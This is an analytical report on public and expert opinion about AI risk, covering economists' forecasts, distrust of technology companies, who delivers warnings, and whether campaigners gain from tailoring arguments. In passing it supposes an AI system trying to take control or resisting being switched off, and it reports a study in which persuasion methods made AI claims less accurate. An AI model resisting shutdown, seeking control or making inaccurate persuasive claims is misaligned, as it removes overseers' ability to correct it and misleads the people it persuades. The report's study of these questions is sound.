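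One possible reason is that people who know what AI can do find it easier to imagine AI doing their job. Few people have that knowledge, judging by the 24% in Battiston and colleagues' survey who knew how ChatGPT works. However, Heinrich and Witko couldn't assign knowledge at random, so people who knew about technology may also have differed in age, education or occupation. Knowing about technology is also different from economic literacy. A software engineer may understand how a language model works without knowing what happens to employment when the price of software falls.

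Using AI had almost the opposite effect in a British experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge two persuasive texts and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

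People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity and that the government should limit some of its uses. The margin of error is up to about 6 points, so the smaller effects are less certain.

On average, the ChatGPT group was no more afraid of losing their jobs than the control group. But among people without a degree, 14% of the ChatGPT group feared losing their job to someone better with technology, compared with 6% of the control group. Graduates' fear did not change significantly. Perhaps people without degrees saw how much ChatGPT could help a competitor who used it well.

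Using ChatGPT also made people more supportive of government training programmes and led them to describe themselves as slightly more left-wing. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people felt safe themselves but worried about others. Using ChatGPT therefore made them less keen on limiting AI but more willing to help the people it might harm, two policies that campaigners often group together.

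People can learn little about the risk of catastrophe from half an hour with a useful chatbot. The tasks showed ChatGPT helping someone with an email, but they could not show whether a much more powerful system would be safe. People who have just had a good experience may base their answers about humanity's future on it. The AI of 2023 was also far weaker than today's, and someone who watches a current system do a whole day's work might feel less secure.

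Regular use may have a different effect from a single session. The Phoenix Center, an American policy research group, estimated how readily concern about AI's effect on society becomes concern for oneself. It puts this "translation rate" at about 0.51 among heavy users of AI and 0.41 among light users. The comparison isn't an experiment, and heavy users may have jobs that AI is more likely to change. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people will stop worrying as they get used to AI.

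### What do economists expect from AI?

Most economists, the obvious example of an economically literate audience, expect AI to matter without transforming the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public. The economists' median forecast was for the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than most official projections.

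The economists made this forecast even though they expected AI to keep improving. On average, they gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" one, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, so economists might give different odds today.

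Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year. They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half the fall, or 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth. These would be large changes, but the United States has had similar growth and inequality before.

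The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the reasons economists gave:

- Businesses took decades to turn electricity and personal computers into higher productivity.
- Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.
- An ageing population, trade wars and other problems could offset some of the gains.
- Work that still needs people could hold back the rest of the economy.

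An economist who is convinced that AI will soon outperform people may still expect its effects on the economy to be gradual. When Karger and colleagues asked experts to assume the same level of AI progress, most of their disagreement about the long-run economy remained, and it was larger within the groups of experts than between them. By contrast, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of growth forecasts largely to a disagreement about capabilities. AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, and economists usually don't.

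Economists and the public also favored different policies. Only 14% of economists supported job guarantees, compared with 57% of the public, and 37% supported a universal basic income, compared with 48% of the public. About 72% of economists supported retraining. The sample included only 69 economists, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap on job guarantees is much too large to be due to chance.

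Later surveys also found economists fairly optimistic. ANI's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 69% of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected AI to bring meaningful productivity gains within a year. UDN's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* reports that 54% of the 94 economists in a Financial Times survey expected AI to increase growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all of the G20 countries over the next decade. The survey pointed to no mass unemployment, and events so far have mostly been consistent with that. But Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks the layoffs are only delayed and expects a job market with little hiring or firing to last another year.

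Someone can know a great deal of economics and still be worried about AI. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, said in an open letter that institutions "must act now", according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026). They said AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, and put many people out of work. The signatories chose to sign, so they don't represent all economists.

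### Are economists right to doubt a catastrophe?

These surveys mostly covered growth, jobs and inequality, and someone can make moderate forecasts about those and still fear extinction. An economist who sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 and a 90% chance of ordinary growth would still give ordinary growth as their median forecast, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. Some of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey mentioned existential risk when they explained their forecasts.

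Economists have since found the subject harder to ignore. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column from a University of Chicago centre that regularly polls economists, reports that estimates of the chance of extinction reached the wider media in September 2026, after current and former Anthropic staff said the danger was real.

The economists' reasons for expecting gradual change can also support scepticism about catastrophe. People predicted mass unemployment from the steam engine and electricity, and it didn't happen. If AI spreads slowly, people will have time to notice dangerous behaviour and correct it while the stakes are still low. An AI system that tried to take control would need chips, electricity and factories. People could refuse to supply these, and building more capacity takes years. Companies also have a commercial reason to make AI controllable, since few customers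 will pay for a system that ignores their instructions.

Slow adoption across the economy doesn't rule out a catastrophe, which might need only one very capable system or one group of people misusing it. Designing a dangerous virus, for example, wouldn't require most businesses to be using AI. History is also a weaker guide here than it is for jobs, because earlier technologies such as the steam engine couldn't make plans or try to stop people from switching them off.

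Economics gives a reason to worry about AI companies' incentives. A company that releases a powerful AI system keeps the profits, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, and after human extinction no one would be left to sue it. Companies in that position tend to spend too little on safety, just as a factory owner spends too little on preventing pollution. Private bargaining, the remedy described by the Coase theorem, is unlikely to solve this because billions of people, let alone future generations, can't negotiate with a few AI companies.

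On balance, economists' scepticism carries more weight on employment than on extinction. Economists have studied technology's effect on jobs for generations, but their evidence has little bearing on whether developers can control systems more capable than people. It does help with the narrower question of how long AI might take to gain enough physical resources to be dangerous.

An argument may also shift economists' views and still leave them sceptical. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a writer who doubts that AI will bring a sudden break in history, suggests that the two sides remain far apart because of their starting beliefs. For example, suppose an economist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and an AI researcher puts it at 30%, and both then see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.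 Each should triple their odds. The economist moves to about 3% and the researcher to about 56%, so they disagree by more percentage points than before, even though both have updated correctly on the evidence.

An economist who accepts a 3% chance of catastrophe may already have enough reason to support safety tests, because people buy insurance and governments regulate nuclear power against much smaller risks.

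## Does distrust of big tech make people more receptive?

Nobody has shown that people who distrust technology companies respond more strongly to warnings about AI. Americans who distrust AI companies are more likely to want AI slowed down, but the surveys that found this only recorded what people already thought. Distrust could make a warning either more or less persuasive.

Distrust of big technology companies could increase support for regulation while making the companies' own warnings less persuasive. Someone who thinks that these companies put profit before safety has a reason to want them restrained, but may also hear Sam Altman warn about AI and conclude that he is advertising how powerful OpenAI's products are, or seeking rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

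### Distrust among Harris and Trump voters

Much of the polling on this comes from Blue Rose Research, an American firm that tests political messages. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* and *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) report its online surveys from December 2025 to March 2026. Each survey in the table had between 5,000 and 6,600 respondents.

| View | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
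|---|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite | 64% | 88% | 67% | 41% |
| Helping workers who lose jobs to AI matters more than incentives for tech companies, even if it limits profits | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Tech companies shouldn't make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | 55% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| A small group of tech companies shouldn't make the decisions about AI alone | 69% | 72% | 65% | 68% |

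Harris and Trump voters were 47 points apart on whether the system is rigged, but only 4 points apart on whether a few companies should make the decisions about AI. When they had to choose whom they trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centres, Harris voters picked big tech companies 26% of the time and Trump voters 27%. A speaker who begins by calling the economy rigged may therefore lose many Trump voters who would have agreed that a few companies have too much control over AI.

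Blue Rose also asked whether people trust reassurances about AI from "leaders in government and the technology industry". When these leaders say AI won't cause widespread job losses, 67% distrust them and 26% trust them. When they say AI's productivity gains will benefit everyone, 56% distrust them and 36% trust them. Blue Rose gives no breakdown by vote for either result. The question also combines politicians with executives, so a Democrat who answered in March 2026 may have been thinking of Donald Trump.

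*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, criticises the surveys for offering false choices. The options in the question about workers, for example, were to help people who lose their jobs or to let companies "profit while eliminating jobs". Someone who thinks AI will make most workers better off had no good answer. This probably exaggerated support for limiting profits, though it doesn't explain why Harris and Trump voters differed.

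Some of ITIF's other objections are weaker. It says Blue Rose primed people with talk of an economy that uses technology to "further stack the deck", but that phrase comes from the commentary on the slides, not from the question. ITIF also prefers a result showing that 44% were optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic, but on another question in the same slides, about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

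### Do attacks on big tech win people over?

Blue Rose combined the results of experiments on more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts, made between January 2025 and March 2026. The videos covered many topics, and the firm measured how much each one increased support for Democrats. It found that populist videos about AI increased support more than videos on other topics did.

Support for Democrats is a different outcome from concern about AI risk. A Republican might become much more worried about AI after watching a video but still vote Republican, and this measure would show no effect. Another viewer might switch to the Democrats because of something else in the video. In the example Blue Rose published, a narrator warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that "mega-corporations" will keep the profits. The narrator then promises a guaranteed job, protected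 income of up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing. Any of those promises could win votes from people who don't care about AI.

The 75% figure makes the video hard to use honestly. ITIF says the figure has no credible empirical basis, and it far exceeds the job losses that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected even if AI advanced rapidly.

Blue Rose also tested written messages for America Is All In, a climate coalition. The table shows how much some of them increased support for a candidate for governor, and the share of messages each one beat.

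| Message | Increase in support | Share of messages beaten |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights | 1.9 points | 95% |
| The government should protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 points | 92% |
| AI companies should build in protections for children | 1.3 points | 68% |
| A candidate should stand up to Trump and "Big Tech billionaires" over data centres | 0.6 points | 30% |
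| A governor is standing up to Big Tech over the cost of data centres | 0.6 points | 28% |

Blue Rose concludes that messages about abstract ideas such as fairness and corruption are less effective. But the two messages attacking big tech were also the only ones in the table about data centres, which may be why they did worse. The most successful message also criticised companies, promising to stop corporations from "hiding behind algorithms". Perhaps criticism of companies works better when the message also offers people a clear protection. All the effects are small, and the best and worst messages in the table are only 1.3 points apart.

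Blue Rose works for the Democratic side of American politics. It says that it serves campaigns and progressive organisations and that its name symbolises "turning blue what is now red". In 2025, it tested 63 messages against a Republican budget bill for the Democratic Party's House and Senate campaign committees, which published the results in *Republicans’ Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026* (2025). A month later, it addressed *Reconciliation Polling* (2025) to Senate Majority PAC, which helps elect Democrats to the Senate. Campaigns that pay for message tests want accurate results, so these clients are no reason to dismiss the firm's numbers, but they help explain why it measures votes instead of concern about AI, and they may affect which results it publishes.

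### Do people who distrust technology companies want stricter rules?

Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 19 countries, using monthly surveys of roughly 1,000 people in each. People said whether AI was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country, and Morning Consult averaged the answers into a fear score. Countries with less trust in the technology industry had higher scores. The United States had the second-highest score and China the second-lowest.

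A pattern between countries need not hold between people, as this invented example shows.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust technology companies | 80% | 40% |
| Share of trusting people who fear AI | 30% | 60% |
| Share of distrustful people who fear AI | 30% | 60% |

Country B has less trust and more fear, but within each country trusting and distrustful people are equally afraid. Something else must account for the difference between the countries. For instance, Country B might have more office jobs that AI could take over and more news about technology scandals. Morning Consult suggests that people in wealthy countries may be more fearful because more of them do white-collar work. With only 19 countries, it's hard to separate that explanation from one based on trust.

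Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey allows comparisons between people in the same country. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation. In the full results, people with high trust in these firms supported regulation slightly more than people with low trust, the opposite of what one might expect. The difference was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.16.

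In a second analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg divided people only into those who agreed that AI requires regulation and everyone else. People with high trust had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, a statistically significant difference. One possible reason is that some people choose high numbers on every scale, so they report both high trust and strong agreement. Either way, these results provide no evidence that distrust directly increases support for regulation.

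Distrust of companies could still increase support for regulation indirectly, by making people see AI as riskier. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis can't rule this out because it adjusts for perceived risk, which means it compares people who see AI as equally risky.

Trust also made some difference to who people thought should write the rules. When choosing between hypothetical proposals, people with high trust in technology companies preferred government to company authority only slightly, and less strongly than people with low trust did. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

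*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer link between distrust and support for restrictions in a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Its measure of trust in the AI industry averaged answers about whether people trusted AI companies, whether developers put safety before profits, and whether developers could control all current and future versions of an AI. Respondents also answered questions about slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans.

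The table shows how support changed with each additional standard deviation of trust in the industry, after adjusting for demographics, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government and in AI itself.

| | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjusting for perceived risk | −0.27 standard deviations | −0.11 standard deviations |
| Adjusting for perceived risk | −0.14 standard deviations | +0.05 (not significant) |

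The effect of −0.27 standard deviations is about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. Adjusting for perceived risk removes roughly half of this effect and all of the link with bans. This fits the idea that people who distrust AI companies want restrictions partly because they see more danger. Perceived risk was a much stronger predictor of support than trust in the industry.

The link may be partly built into the questions, though. Bullock and colleagues count doubt that developers can control future AI as distrust of the industry, but that doubt is already a worry about loss of control. They also measured everything in a single survey, so they can't tell whether distrust of the industry makes people fear AI or the reverse.

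The difference between the two studies probably has several causes. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in technology companies in general and about regulation of any kind, which could include very mild rules, while Bullock and colleagues asked about AI developers and about slowing or banning AI. A person who trusts technology companies might accept a safety standard but oppose a ban.

An earlier survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that Americans who trusted companies to develop or manage AI were no more supportive of developing it than those who didn't. But in studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who trusted the institutions responsible were more supportive of the technology. Most people in 2019 had never used a chatbot, so they may not yet have associated AI with particular companies.

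In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who distrusted companies on AI tended to distrust governments on it too (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). A listener who believes that AI companies are reckless may therefore need to hear why a regulator would do better. Support for slowing AI was higher among people who thought governments could regulate it effectively, after adjusting for their trust in companies and their other views.

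### Which companies do people distrust?

Many Americans distrust the technology industry on AI but like some of its largest companies. Blue Rose found that only 27% trusted technology companies to do the right thing in developing AI. In December 2025, however, 78% had a favourable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon. OpenAI was less popular, with 29% favourable and 36% unfavourable. Most people (79%) hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to say.

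An attack on "big tech" may therefore remind people of a search engine or delivery service they like, even if the speaker means the companies' plans for AI. Naming a specific decision by one company might avoid this, though Blue Rose didn't test it.

Opinions of some AI companies have also divided by party. The 2026 Axios Harris poll scores companies on reputation. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reports. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th out of 100 companies, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

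Anthropic's result may differ partly because of its dispute with the Trump administration. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to let the government use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute may have improved Democrats' opinion of the company. But the poll hadn't included Anthropic before (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score for comparison.

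The Washington Times also says that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but the scores it reports don't support this. Democrats rate OpenAI 12 points lower than Republicans do, which doesn't mean they rate it close to zero. The gap could also have grown because Republicans came to like the company more.

People who think well of a company aren't necessarily more persuaded by its chief executive's warnings. Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, yet in the first round of Engagious' dial tests, warnings from Altman and two other AI executives convinced liberals more than conservatives. Conservatives may like OpenAI because they see it as a successful American company, and a warning from Altman doesn't fit that image.

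Hostility to big tech is widespread among Democrats. The New Republic's *Rank-and-File Dems to Leaders* reports a January 2026 survey of 2,421 Democratic voters in which 77% wanted to regulate or break up big tech. The magazine's graphic shortens this to "77% want to break up big tech", a much more radical position. In a poll for an advocacy group, described in *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*, 73% of working-class voters agreed that AI "should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer". Few people would disagree with that, whatever they thought about AI's dangers.

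### Are companies' warnings just marketing?

Some critics believe that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their technology for their own benefit. Saying that a product could threaten humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Some critics also suspect that companies want regulation that would keep out competitors. *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows* quotes a report that some critics suspect Google, Microsoft and OpenAI of this.

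Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million. The larger company might therefore welcome the rule, even if it did little for safety. The suspicion that large companies support rules for their own advantage is less plausible when a rule applies only to the most powerful AI systems, because such a rule would mostly burden the largest companies.

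*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) discusses the broader danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry influences regulation to serve private interests instead of the public. Companies can do this by weakening rules or by asking for rules that suit them. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the industry's most common arguments are that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. These arguments are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies mainly use frightening warnings to get more regulation.

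Companies can also warn about AI in public while lobbying against rules in private. The consumer group Public Citizen says major AI companies warned of catastrophic risks for years and are now spending heavily on lobbying to win over politicians and the public. Anthropic, however, is a major funder of Public First's campaign for stricter rules. A sceptic could still say Anthropic expects to benefit from those rules.

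A company's warning about AI can be true even if the company stands to gain from it. People can check the warning against tests of AI systems, incidents and the views of researchers who don't work for the companies, just as they can check a locksmith's warning about burglary against crime figures.

But people can't always check the evidence themselves, so they also consider why someone would give a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, then hears an executive warn of one. The listener's estimate should rise to 25% if they believe executives are three times as likely to give such a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, but stay at 10% if they believe executives would say the same thing either way. A former employee who gave up valuable shares to speak out might be more convincing, because few people would do that without believing the danger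 was real.

The same reasoning applies to reassurances. A listener who expects executives to call AI safe whether or not it is should learn nothing when they do. This kind of distrust makes companies' warnings and reassurances less informative, but it doesn't make the listener more worried.

Distrust could make other warnings easier to believe. Someone who thinks companies cut corners won't need much convincing that competition might lead them to release a dangerous AI system. The claim that a very capable system could resist human control is different, because even a careful company could face that problem. This may be one reason arguments about human failures did better than arguments about hostile AI in AI Impacts' survey, though the survey didn't test this explanation.

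It's unclear how many people think the warnings are hype. The main objections Rethink Priorities recorded in 2023 didn't include the idea that companies were exaggerating the danger. More people may believe this now that AI companies are much richer and spend far more on politics.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same AI warning when it comes from an executive, an independent scientist, a former employee or a politician. None appears to have tested how learning about the industry's lobbying beforehand affects their response.

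The closest experiment with results is by Brodeur and colleagues, who tested texts about AI's environmental impact. Negative texts had about the same effect on beliefs whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger made a significant difference to only one, which was how much a positive text increased people's preference for a fridge with AI. With so many outcomes, one significant difference could easily arise by chance.

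The content of the text mattered much more. On scales from −100 to 100, the negative texts increased support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5 points and made people's expectations of AI's impact on humanity 11 points more negative. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which four kinds of messenger made no difference to people's choice of home heating.

These results don't show that a warning from an AI executive would work as well as one from a scientist. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger had an obvious financial interest in making AI sound dangerous, whereas an executive might.

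*Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment in which 635 adults each saw an invented social media post about an AI risk in April 2026. Each post was randomly attributed to an AI system, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science influencer. The researchers measured people's trust in AI before and after, how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI. They have released the data with a description of the method, but that description gives no results.

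Each messenger in that experiment had only about 106 readers, so the margin of error on a difference between two messengers is about 0.27 standard deviations. The experiment could easily miss a small effect. Chinese adults may also react differently from Americans, since Morning Consult found much less fear of AI in China.

Scientists are also an imperfect alternative to executives. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025, which found less trust in AI scientists than in climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI research has harmful unintended consequences. People who believe this may be receptive to a warning about AI, particularly from a scientist who doesn't build it.

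A better experiment would first measure how much people trust AI companies, then show them the same warning from a randomly chosen messenger. A control group would see no warning. Some participants could also learn beforehand that AI companies lobby against safety rules, which might make them more supportive of regulation. Others could learn that some companies support rules that might hurt competitors, which might make them suspicious of the warning.

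Such an experiment would have to be large because it compares effects between groups. Even with two messengers, it would need about 4,000 people for a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and 2,000 more for each additional messenger.

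## Should different audiences be given different arguments?

Campaigners probably shouldn't give different audiences very different arguments. In experiments on other political issues, tailoring a message to its audience often adds little to a good general message, and no published experiment appears to have tested tailored warnings about AI risk. Campaigners disagree more about which argument to put first. Some would start with everyday harms, and others with extinction, the power of AI companies or a few specific safeguards.

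### Start with everyday harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that policymakers act when many groups with different complaints demand action. It compares AI with the environment, where campaigns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single policy agenda. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could similarly lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems.

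John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns about AI, mainly fears extinction but would start by talking to parents about their children and to neighbours about data centres. He says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

The policy writer Anton Leicht warns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. Transformer reports that he worries a movement that takes on everyone's complaints will end up dropping existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts part of this, saying that a campaign could stall at "shallow interventions" such as age limits on chatbots. The Seismic Foundation's message ranking supports starting with jobs and children, but it can't show whether such a campaign would lead to rules to prevent catastrophe.

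### Tell everyone about extinction

Nate Soares takes the opposite view in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares wants people who believe AI could kill everyone to say so "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He argues that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of the idea, which makes them more likely to dismiss it. The Harvard talk offers some support for speaking plainly. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, although the audience had chosen to attend.

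Speaking plainly doesn't help if few people hear it. The campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A video that reaches 200 times as many people could change more minds even if it were much less persuasive.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* objects that people find this warning hard to act on. It points out that some town hall meetings about data centres had to move outdoors to fit everyone, while protests about AI safety remain small. It also cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more talk of existential risk. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which also cites Seismic's research, says concern has held steady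 at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions. Even if concern did fall, that wouldn't show the warnings caused the drop.

### Campaign against corporate power

*We are fighting a shared battle* argues that AI companies are the main source of danger, whichever harm people fear most. "If the problem is power, then we ought to fight it with power," it says. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes a similar argument in Transformer. He says the deeper problem is that the investors and executives behind AI answer to nobody, and he calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of it.

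This strategy gives people an opponent they can pressure. Customers can leave a company, workers can organise, and voters can support candidates who want to restrain it. Blue Rose's populist videos about AI also did well at increasing support for Democrats.

The obvious drawback is that the campaign could become tied to one party. A reader warned in a comment at Transformer that "a purely lefty movement is not going to move a right wing administration". That is one person's opinion, but Trump voters are much less likely than Harris voters to think America is rigged for the elite. Weakening the companies also wouldn't solve the problem of loss of control, because a government laboratory that built the same AI system could lose control of it too.

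### Ask both parties for the same safeguards

A campaigner could instead ask everyone to support a few specific rules, such as an off switch and safety tests before release. Supporters wouldn't have to fear a catastrophe or agree on why a rule was needed. No prominent campaigner seems to have set this out as a complete strategy, but the AI Policy Institute's polls and the Engagious sessions both support it.

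Leicht thinks that safety advocates' best assets are experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

But a rule that nearly everyone likes may not matter much to anyone, and groups may struggle to agree on which rule to ask for. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how little connects Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence. It reports a suggestion that such groups meet regularly to find a common aim, but says many people doubt this would work.

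### When does tailoring help?

Suppose a campaigner has one message about jobs and another about national security, and half the audience is liberal and half conservative. These invented figures show how many percentage points each message would add to support for safety tests.

| | Jobs message | Security message |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +6 | +2 |
| Conservatives | +4 | +3 |

The jobs message works better than the security message with both liberals and conservatives, even though conservatives respond more to the security message than liberals do. If everyone hears the jobs message, support rises by 5 points on average. If conservatives hear the security message instead, the average rise is only 4.5 points.

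Tailoring helps only if different messages work best for different groups. If the security message moved conservatives by 5 points instead of 3, giving each group the message that works better for it would raise support by an average of 5.5 points, only half a point more than using the jobs message for everyone. That gain would disappear if one person in five got the wrong message.

Finding out which message conservatives preferred would also be expensive. To measure a one-point difference in effect with a margin of error of one point, researchers would need about 19,000 conservatives for each message.

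### What experiments on tailoring have found

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared tailored and generic messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against Americans' existing views on immigration (1,862 people) or on the role of teachers' political views in schools (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic argument, and others read one tailored to their own traits and beliefs. Two more groups had a short conversation with GPT-4, which argued with one group and encouraged the other to find their own reasons to change their minds.

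The messages and conversations moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. The customised message did no better than the generic one, although Argyle and colleagues had expected it to. The conversations in which people looked for their own reasons were often the least effective. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they may have missed a small benefit, such as the half-point gain in the invented example.

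One possible reason for the result is that GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to each person. By contrast, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested video adverts for an immigration bill and a universal basic income on more than 23,000 people, then used their responses to choose adverts for another 5,000, as MIT News' *Study* describes.

Choosing an advert by one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. Using several traits brought no further benefit, and the gain varied a lot between the two policies. Adverts usually have small effects, so even a 70% gain is small in absolute terms. It would raise a 2-point shift in opinion to 3.4 points.

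Some studies make tailoring look better by comparing it with messages chosen at random. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, found that targeting anti-Biden adverts produced large gains over choosing them at random. On the figures in the table above, choosing messages at random would raise support by 3.75 points on average. Giving each group its better message would add 1.25 points, but both groups would get the jobs message, so none of that gain would come from tailoring.

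*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small but consistent gains from matching adverts to people's personalities. It estimated that tailoring would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But it measured how persuasive people thought the adverts were, not whether the adverts changed their views. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than the best untargeted message.

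The largest study also found little benefit from tailoring arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which AI systems tried to persuade people about political issues. Giving the AI information about the person moved opinion by only an extra 0.43 percentage points. Telling it to use moral reframing worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive.

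This suggests that a campaigner should put more effort into finding good evidence than into matching arguments to voters' values. However, a person giving a speech may not have the same effect as an AI in conversation. The evidence also has to be true, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate.

Tailoring an argument to the wrong audience can make it less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Similarly, a liberal who hears an argument that seems written for conservatives may decide that it has nothing to do with them.

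It probably makes sense for a campaign with little money to test several messages and use the best one with most people. American campaigns already run such tests on a large scale. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 617 adverts that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people.

### Do people who fear one AI risk fear the others?

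If worry about jobs made people worry about extinction too, a campaigner could raise concern about extinction by talking about jobs. People who worry about one AI risk do tend to worry about others. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey in which Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate 16 worries from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, superintelligence thirteenth and the suffering of AI systems last.

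All 16 worries were positively correlated with each other, with an average correlation of 0.48. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying causes that could explain many answers, found that one factor accounted for about half of the variation. These two results are nearly the same fact, though Travis M. treats them as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern. If every pair of worries had a correlation of 0.48, the main factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

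The correlations don't show that raising one worry raises another. An anxious person might rate both job losses and superintelligence at 3, while a relaxed person rates both at 1. If a speech about jobs raised each person's worry about jobs by half a point and left their worry about superintelligence unchanged, the two worries would still be perfectly correlated, because the anxious person would still score higher on both. General anxiety, distrust of technology or a habit of choosing high numbers could produce the survey's correlations even if raising one worry has no effect on another.

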